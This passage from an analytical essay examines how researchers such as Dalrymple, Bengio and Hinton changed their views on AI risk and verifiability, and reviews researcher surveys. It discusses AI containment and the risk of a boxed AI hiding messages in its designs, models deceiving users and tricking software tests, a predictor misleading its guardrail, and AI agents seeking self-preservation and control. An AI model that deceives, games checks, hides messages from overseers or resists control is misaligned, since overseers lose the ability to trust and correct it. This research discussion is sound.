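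Dalrymple's two accounts of that change differ. In January he traced it to AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol. In July he traced it to a later version, AlphaGo Zero, and specifically ruled out the original. AlphaGo Zero had beaten the original without learning from human games, as the original had, which suggested to him that an AI could do without human values too. That reason fits only AlphaGo Zero, so he had either simplified the story in January or tidied it up by July. The 2012 comment is better evidence than either account because he wrote it at the time.

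Dalrymple then worked for a time as a philosophy researcher at Oxford, looking for a way to train a network towards wisdom. When he did not find one, he went back to formal methods and containment, which led to the ARIA programme. His work on proof therefore explains little of his fear, because he was already afraid that capable AI would not be good and saw proof as a way to use it anyway.

He had probed each new language model since GPT-2 to see whether it was becoming wise, and until 2025 he thought none was. He calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be moving in the right direction, and most later models went further.

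Alfour and Dalrymple (known as davidad) debate whether goodness is a natural concept in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*. Dalrymple thinks it is, and that different minds would discover it for themselves, as Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians both discovered the quadratic equation. He thinks recent models have grasped this concept rather than merely copying human values. He still believes that a system can have strategic ability without morality, as AlphaGo Zero does. But he thinks that in practice the most efficient way to gain that ability involves learning nearly every human concept, including goodness.

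Some of Dalrymple's evidence is published. Researchers fine-tuned language models on insecure computer code, and the models also began to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training in one kind of good behaviour should spread to others. The experiment shows bad behaviour spreading. He believed recent work had shown that good behaviour spreads too, but couldn't remember who had done it.

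Most of Dalrymple's evidence comes from talking to the models. He told Alfour that existing benchmarks capture goodness poorly and question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all, but that someone with over 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. This is behavioural testing without most of the precautions that make tests convincing. MYCIN's judges all rated the same prescriptions and didn't know that one prescriber was a computer, whereas Dalrymple knows which model he is talking to and chooses his own questions. A model that had learned to sound wise to people like him might also pass his test.

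He admitted on the podcast, "I can't even transfer the evidence," and told listeners not to adopt his view just because he was so convinced.

Judging by his numbers, he is nevertheless very confident. He divides the remaining 5% into five dangers of roughly one percentage point each, such as an engineered pandemic, and only one of the five is that he is wrong about AI tending towards wisdom. If being wrong would put the risk back at 70%, one percentage point implies only about a 1.4% chance that he is wrong. The figures are rough, and he gave 5–8% in January, but in either case he has greatly lowered his estimate of the risk because of evidence that nobody else can examine.

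### Why Alfour was not persuaded

Gabriel Alfour, the co-founder of Conjecture, said he had expected Dalrymple's conversion. He thinks people's brains adapt to whatever they spend hours with, whether or not they believe it. Someone who had to inspect thousands of portraits of Joe Biden, for example, would develop a taste in them. Dalrymple partly conceded the point. If he had cared only about keeping his own judgement sound, he said, "I would have stayed away from LLMs." But he thought it was more important to find out what was happening inside them.

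Alfour also objected that the models regularly lie to him, in conversation and when writing code. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive users, but compared them to a student who understands calculus and still gets exam questions wrong. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who never understood it, and is more likely to improve with practice. This could be true of the models, but it makes his claim harder to refute, because a lie is no longer strong evidence against it. To support the claim, someone would have to show that the models' lies follow the pattern his theory predicts.

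The evidence Alfour wanted was more ordinary. Researchers could put models in many realistic moral situations and classify how they acted, or ask people both men considered experts in morality. He also said that if goodness were a natural concept that someone had worked out, he would expect to see, for example, widely accepted answers to long-running disputes about abortion or euthanasia. Dalrymple made a checkable prediction that much of the confusion over classic moral dilemmas would dissolve by 2032.

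They disagreed less about software. Alfour wouldn't use the models in critical systems, and Dalrymple wouldn't either "without requiring them to use formal verification tools".

### What Dalrymple kept

Dalrymple still thinks his original plan could work technically. People would keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed computer and ask it only for things that have one correct answer, a safeguard that Ammann also suggested. Suppose they want a design for a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, so the AI could pick one whose shape hides a message. To prevent this, they add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as asking for the smoothest design and then the one with the most even curvature, until the AI can prove that only one design is best. Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5–12% of GDP.

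The proofs would still rest on explicit scientific models, which could include neural networks only if the networks' errors were proven to be small. His main reason for giving up on the plan was political and unrelated to whether networks can be verified. He no longer expects governments to agree to it. He cites a report that China is working to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which he thinks gives every country a reason to keep racing.

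Dalrymple now wants well-behaved AIs to use proofs to show each other that they can be trusted, instead of having all advanced AI confined. He also relies on there being many AIs. If each of twenty AIs has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning on its owners on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that a majority do so on the same day is less than one in a billion billion billion. But copies of one model could all fail for the same reason, and then the chance might be close to one in 1,000. Dalrymple therefore wants a mixture of models, though he thinks giving copies of one model different standing instructions would probably be enough.

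He also still distrusts careless specifications. He urges companies not to train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, such as software tests. A model that tricks the tests gets the same reward as one that does the work, and he thinks this teaches models to be deceptive in general. He makes a partial exception for proofs checked in Lean.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio had been committed to neural networks. In April 2026 he discussed his change of mind with Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin reminded him that a newspaper had quoted him in 2019 calling some fears about AI "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had been talking about the Terminator films, but said he had also been "hiding behind the belief" that any real danger was very far off.

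Yoshua Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade. He had read Stuart Russell's book, and one of his students was very worried. He says he paid the arguments little attention because he was working on making AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He denies that money was the reason. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the danger seem much closer, and he says his love for his children overcame his wish to look away.

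This is an unusually direct admission that a researcher's own work shaped his view of safety. However, he says he already knew that neural networks were "by construction, very difficult to control". By his account, commitment to his work affected how much he worried, but not how hard he thought networks were to control. He was also explaining a former view that he now considers mistaken. Wiblin pointed out that people on the other side explain away his own fears by saying that he read too much science fiction.

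### A predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit institute in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. He would keep large neural networks, the usual training method and much of the usual data, but train the network to estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting what a person would write.

An ordinary language model trained on a company's claim that its new drug is safe learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would record only that the company made the claim, then look for an explanation. If half of such drugs are safe, and companies make the claim about all the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones, the claim raises the probability that this drug is safe from 50% to only 53%. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems would enter the data as facts. A second component would suggest intermediate statements, like the steps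 of an argument, which the system could show users as reasons for its answer.

The training must also ignore what happens after the system answers. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, so customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. Rewarding the AI for being right would teach it to make self-fulfilling predictions. Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of data, so its training would not reward it for influencing anyone.

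Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before the system releases an answer, the same predictor estimates the chance of harm if the system gives the answer and if it withholds it. If those chances are 2% and 0.1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 20, so the system would withhold the answer if its operators allowed only a factor of 10.

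Training could still produce a dangerous predictor that misleads the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely under their assumptions. Such a predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few of the predictors that training could produce do this, and their training does not reward it.

Suppose a disaster requires thirty particular errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all thirty is one in 10³⁰. If a single false belief could cause them all, the chance might be as high as one in ten. So the result depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare, which the researchers support with arguments about how many different errors are possible.

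Bengio asks for a mathematical proof about how developers train a network. This doesn't require anyone to read the weights or check each trained network separately, the way Reluplex does. It also lets him ask for a guarantee without giving up neural networks, which he has spent his career on.

He and his colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of the system. They measure harm by what someone could reasonably predict from the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers missing from the data, such as the danger to the campers below the reservoir. The whole design depends on sorting claims from facts correctly, but they give only requirements for doing this, not a finished method.

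### Objections to Scientist AI

Companies want AI that acts, but a predictor only answers questions. Bengio told Wiblin that the predictor could first monitor other companies' AI agents. Later, developers could build an agent from it by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal safely. He believes he can extend the guarantee to such agents, but the July proof covers only the predictor. One listener compared an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI fires by itself, and expected the second to win.

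Bengio suggested that Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already have. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the theory paper in July, so his first reason no longer applies.

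The system may also come too late. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. That is a good argument for funding the work, but it doesn't make the system more likely to be ready in time.

Another listener imagined asking a Scientist AI whether a plan for building superintelligence would end in disaster, and hearing that the chance was 88.5%. The listener objected that some developers wouldn't ask, and that others would go ahead anyway to beat the reckless ones. Bengio largely accepts this kind of objection. He says technical safety is not enough without international agreements, because someone could remove the guardrail.

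LawZero started with US$30 million in June 2025 and later passed US$35 million in funding, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that by February 2026 the lab planned to expand to more than 200 staff. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) says in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to supply computing power in Canada.

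The full amount would be a little under three times the budget of ARIA's programme, but a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions. In April, LawZero planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. It also planned to fine-tune existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the guarantee.

### Hinton's fear and his old quarrel

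Hinton has worked on neural networks since he arrived at the University of Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. His supervisor there, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up neural networks for symbolic AI, partly because of a program by Terry Winograd that could follow English instructions about moving blocks (Galanos and Hinton, 2024, an oral history interview). Hinton adds that Longuet-Higgins liked "clean, neat things" and disliked probabilities. The two had shouting matches, and Hinton kept promising to switch to symbolic AI if his networks didn't work within six months, then asking for another six.

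Like LeCun, Hinton remembers critics who wanted a training method guaranteed to find the right answer. They assumed networks with several layers would get stuck on bad solutions, and he says that for years nobody checked. This helps explain why both men were wary of demands for theoretical assurance, though Hinton was recalling a dispute he had won.

In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton wanted regulators to judge AI by its performance. He left Google at the end of April 2023 and began to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He says he left because he was old, but used the opportunity to speak. Working for Google could explain his 2018 view more easily than the warnings he made after leaving.

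He remained committed to neural networks. He says he focused on extinction because many people dismissed it as science fiction and claimed that language models understand nothing, which was "the line taken by good old fashioned AI people". He thought they were deeply wrong. His warning therefore partly continued his old argument with symbolic AI, since someone who thinks a network only repeats text has less reason to fear it than someone who thinks it understands.

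He expects AI agents to develop wishes of their own. Engineers would have to build some self-preservation into an intelligent robot so that it didn't damage itself, and it would soon learn that having more control makes every other goal easier to achieve. He calls controlling a superintelligent being "improbable, but maybe possible".

Hinton did not tell Galanos whether regulators should now require explanations. The closest he came was saying that each new way of displaying what a network is doing shows researchers that they were wrong about it. He values looking inside networks as a research method, but that is consistent with his opposition to a legal requirement in 2018. His new fear makes it harder to defend trusting a system because it performs well, since an AI with its own goals might behave well until its tests are over. His view of the danger has definitely changed, but there is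 no clear evidence that he has drawn this conclusion from it.

### The same news, different conclusions

LeCun shared Hinton and Bengio's connectionist allegiance and saw the same advances, but they became alarmed while his position hardly changed. He defended testing in 2017 and again in 2023, and in 2026 he still did not fear extinction. In 2024, Hinton described him as believing that people will be able to make AI do what they want because they build it. Bengio's explanation, that people want to feel good about their work, could apply to LeCun, but also to almost anyone else who disagrees with Bengio.

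Alfour was pessimistic in December 2022 and still pessimistic when he debated Dalrymple in 2026. He has experience with language models, having fine-tuned many of them. He and Dalrymple mainly disagree about how much weight to give an impression formed over hundreds of hours of conversation.

Hinton, Bengio and Dalrymple all changed their minds, but none of them gives a theorem or experiment about verifying networks as the original reason. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when AI became much more capable, and Dalrymple became hopeful because of how it behaved. Growing capability also led ARIA to move its money away from machine learning. Even Longuet-Higgins's move to symbolic AI followed an impressive demonstration.

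Bengio's second change is the exception, because a result about safety changed his mind. Between late 2025 and April 2026 he became much more hopeful about preventing AI from acting on hidden goals, which he credits to about eight months of mathematical work. He now thinks that people using AI to seize power are probably a greater danger than AI escaping control by accident. But the result was his own, and it concerned a system that nobody had yet built at full scale. It would be more telling if the proof persuaded someone with no stake in it.

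These cases are also not independent. Dalrymple and Bengio co-wrote the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple says that Andrew Critch, a friend and fellow safety researcher, also put the risk at seventy-something percent in 2022 and has since lowered his estimate to below 50%, partly because of their conversations.

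## What surveys, interviews and citation data show

Hinton, Bengio and Dalrymple may not be typical of researchers with similar training. Surveys can reach hundreds or thousands of people, including many who never give interviews. But a survey can reveal the influence of allegiance only if it records both which approach each person was committed to and how far they think anyone can check an AI system, and if someone then compares the answers.

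### How much symbolic AI do researchers think is needed?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded when most AI was symbolic, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who responded, about a fifth were students, two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and just over half were in North America. The report doesn't give a response rate.

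About 260 respondents to AAAI's survey chose to answer its questions on reasoning. Asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8% put it at 50% or more. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* called this a strong consensus, but the full results are more evenly balanced, with only 24.8% putting the minimum at 75% or more and 38.2% putting it at 25% or less. The majority therefore depends on the remaining 37%, who put it at or a little above half, as someone with no firm view might.

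According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the "vast majority" of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, but the article gives no percentage. The Decoder reports a figure for a slightly different question, with 76% saying that scaling up existing AI was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A researcher could hold that view and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed.

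When AAAI asked what research would make AI more trustworthy, 77% of respondents rated new neural network architectures as important or very important. Getting models to describe their reasoning came second with 70%, and replacing neural networks with understandable models got 61%. Since large majorities favored each side's remedies, many respondents must have supported both.

### Explanations matter more to them than guarantees

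AAAI also asked what a process needs before it counts as reasoning. Of those who answered, 72.5% said it must be possible to provide explanations, 37.4% required guaranteed correctness, and 23.7% required a formal system and solver. So even in a sample sympathetic to symbolic AI, about twice as many people required explanations they could inspect as required guaranteed correctness.

The chapter's chairs, who work in areas such as constraint solving and planning, suggested doing more to communicate the success of formal reasoning. They may be right, but the suggestion also fits their allegiance, since they treated the result as a gap in other people's knowledge.

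The same group rated the importance of "explainability and verifiability", and 71.7% called it very important. This brings AAAI close to measuring both things at once, because it asked the same group how much symbolic AI is needed and how much verifiability matters. But it published only the totals, and these are compatible with almost any relationship:

- Everyone who wanted at least half the techniques to be symbolic may have called verifiability very important, along with only 26% of the others.
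- The two answers may be unrelated, with about 72% of each group calling it very important.
- All of the others may have called it very important, along with only 54% of those who wanted at least half to be symbolic.

AAAI could find out which is true from the answers it already has. Even then, the question combines explanation with verification, and it is about whether they matter, not whether anyone can achieve them. The view that human-level reasoning needs symbols is also an opinion about AI's future, and someone who has spent a career training networks can hold it.

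Although opacity worried these researchers, only 26% chose the black-box nature of AI systems as the biggest challenge in evaluating them. The most common choice was a lack of suitable methods, at 40%, while 18% chose cost and time.

Doubts about neural networks did not lead to support for halting work on them either. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. People who think current methods will fall short of general intelligence may see little need to stop.

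### Will users know an AI's true reasons?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working email addresses. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions would not be especially likely to respond. The journal version adds that most groups responded at similar rates.

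For one question, 912 people judged how likely it was that in 2028 it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons" for a particular choice by a typical leading AI system. Knowing the true reasons meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. Only 20% gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of 10–40%.

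The question covers only one kind of inspection, in which a system explains itself to its users. Someone who expects specialists to read a network's features, or verifiers to prove things about it, could still answer "unlikely". Respondents were more hopeful about 2043. Their median answer was an even chance that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The extra fifteen years may explain the difference, but so may the change in wording from "typical" systems to "at least some".

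Grace and colleagues compared respondents by region, employer, experience and how much they had thought about the subject, but not by their approach to AI. Publication venue is a weak indicator of approach, since NeurIPS and ICML publish mostly machine learning, while AAAI's conference and IJCAI also publish a lot of work on logic and planning. Where the researchers checked, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

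But that comparison could easily miss a difference between the camps. Suppose symbolic researchers made up 10% of the full sample, and only 10% of them thought users would know an AI's true reasons, compared with 20% of everyone else. The overall figure would be 19% instead of 20%. With 912 answers, chance alone can shift the result by two or three points, so this twofold difference between the camps would not show up in the comparison.

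The survey gives better evidence about the influence of employers. In both industry and academia, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This weakens the suspicion that a company salary makes researchers play down the danger. It doesn't rule out a subtler effect on people who, like Lenat, own or run a particular company.

Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Most of the venues specialise in machine learning, so many connectionists evidently share a concern about specifications that is often associated with people who want proofs.

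In response to another question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The examples of such research included formal verification and making machine learning easier to interpret. A connectionist and a logician could therefore give the same answer while wanting different work funded.

AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the survey, with open-source code, in December 2024 and answered questions about the survey's methods in October 2025. Both publications concern the 2023 survey, so the latest published responses about true reasons appear to be three years old. Some of the survey's other forecasts now look too slow. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years.

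### Tool or agent?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this.

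Field's clusters divide researchers by their views on a safety question, whether AI is controllable, and do not match the symbolic and connectionist camps. Hinton and LeCun are both connectionists but would presumably disagree on that question. Field's results suggest that familiarity with safety arguments might explain some differences that look like allegiance. For example, a researcher may dismiss a danger because nobody in their part of the field discusses it.

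The influence could also run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the danger. Grace and colleagues similarly found that people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median chance of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Here too, worry may have led people to think about the question.

### Seventeen safety researchers

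*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews that Euan McLean conducted with 17 people who work on safety between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them partly for their diversity of opinion and background. He asked open questions, so if six people supported an idea, the other eleven did not necessarily oppose it.

When McLean asked which research would reduce the risk most, mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer. Six people favoured it and two spoke against it, while four favoured behavioural testing. Formal verification is not among the research directions he lists, but he did not ask about it by name.

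Evan Hubinger thought interpretability was essential because developers who change a model's training to make deception less likely can't tell whether the change helps or hurts unless they can look inside the model. Ajeya Cotra thought testing might provide up to "85% of what we need", whereas interpretability might provide everything but had "no traction" and might take too long. Both expected to be checking neural networks, so loyalty to symbols or networks doesn't explain why they chose different methods.

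Nine people thought the case for worrying about AI had relied too heavily on abstract argument. Two of them criticised MIRI for using idealised models of agents, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learner that no computer could run. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that theory-only projects had not worked well and that he expected the same of current ones.

Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, defended its approach. When MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought the best work was now all empirical, but that empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. By this account, researchers should move from theory to experiment as models improve, whatever their allegiance.

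McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available for an interview. He considered this a serious gap because so many of his interviewees criticised the institute. Their absence also limits what the interviews can show about allegiance, because they were the people most likely to say that nobody can adequately check a neural network. Of the four interviewees who discussed whether human-level AI would be made of neural networks, three thought it most likely would be.

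### Who appears in whose references

Citations record what researchers read and use, which may differ from what they say in surveys. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières mapped which authors are cited together in papers about AI. A paper that cites both McCarthy and Hinton, for example, links them on the map. The symbolic and connectionist authors formed largely separate groups.

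The citation data supports the view that there were two research communities with different literatures. It doesn't show how often one side cited the other, and a link between two authors doesn't show whether the citing paper agreed with either. Separate literatures also don't imply separate views of safety, which few of those papers discussed.

More recent publications suggest that the two camps have partly merged. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, counted neurosymbolic papers and found a surge from about 2021, according to Scientific American. Some researchers may have changed their allegiance, and others may have added a fashionable word to their existing work.

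Nobody appears to have published a comparable map of AI safety that separates formal verification from interpretability. Gross and his colleagues combined the two approaches, as did Ladner and Althoff, but a few papers can't show how common such work is.

A fair citation count would need a baseline. If verification papers made up 20% of the safety literature, and interpretability researchers cited without regard to subject, about 20% of their citations would go to verification. A figure of 2% would show that they rarely used that work, but not why. An author might ignore a proof about a tiny network because it doesn't apply to a large one.

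### A survey that could settle it

None of these studies relates researchers' earlier approach to their views of verifiability, and no other published study appears to do so. A survey on this question would first need enough people from each tradition. A random sample of AI authors would include too few symbolic researchers, so the organisers should recruit equal numbers from conferences on logic and formal verification, probabilistic AI, and neural networks.

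If 30% of symbolic researchers and 20% of connectionists gave a particular answer, a survey would need about 290 respondents from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the 15% response rate that AI Impacts achieved, the organisers would need to invite more than 1,900 people per group.

Researchers studying this question should judge allegiance from each person's doctoral thesis and first few papers, not just from a label. Some researchers don't fit a single label. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who will use anything that makes her robots better, told Nature "I'm a magpie" in an article that Scientific American reprinted. Early publications would also show which approach someone worked on before they formed a view about safety. The people who classify the papers should not see the survey answers.

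The questions about verifiability should name the system, the property and the method. For example:

1. How likely is it that, by 2030, someone will prove that a leading language model never reveals a password stored in its instructions?
2. How likely is it that specialists will be able to detect such a leak in advance by inspecting the model's weights and activations?
3. How many failed attempts to extract the password would convince you that the model was safe enough for a hospital to use?
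4. How likely is it that developers could prevent the leak by keeping the password in a separate program that the model cannot read?
5. How would your answers change if the system were a set of written rules with the same abilities?

Naming the method would distinguish real disagreements from cases where people are thinking of different methods. The last question would also show whether people hold both kinds of system to the same standard.

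The survey should record each respondent's employer, financial interests, willingness to take risks, and familiarity with both safety arguments and relevant results. It could include a question, for instance, on whether finding conflicts among chained rules can be as hard as verifying a neural network. If the camps disagreed only when their members did not know such facts, ignorance would explain the disagreement better than allegiance would.

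An experiment within the survey could test for partisanship. Everyone would read the same report about a system that had passed 10,000 tests but had made one decision its engineers could not explain. A random half of each camp would be told that the system was a neural network, and the other half that it was a set of rules. People might reasonably trust the two systems to different degrees, but if connectionists judged the network more leniently than the rules and symbolic researchers did the reverse, that would strongly suggest that allegiance affects how people weigh evidence.

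To separate influence from selection, the organisers would also have to question students before they chose a research group and again a few years later. If future logicians already demanded proof the first time, selection would explain the difference. If the groups began with similar views and later diverged, their training would be the more likely cause. Because AI would also change in the meantime, the organisers would have to question both groups at the same times and compare how much each group's views had changed.
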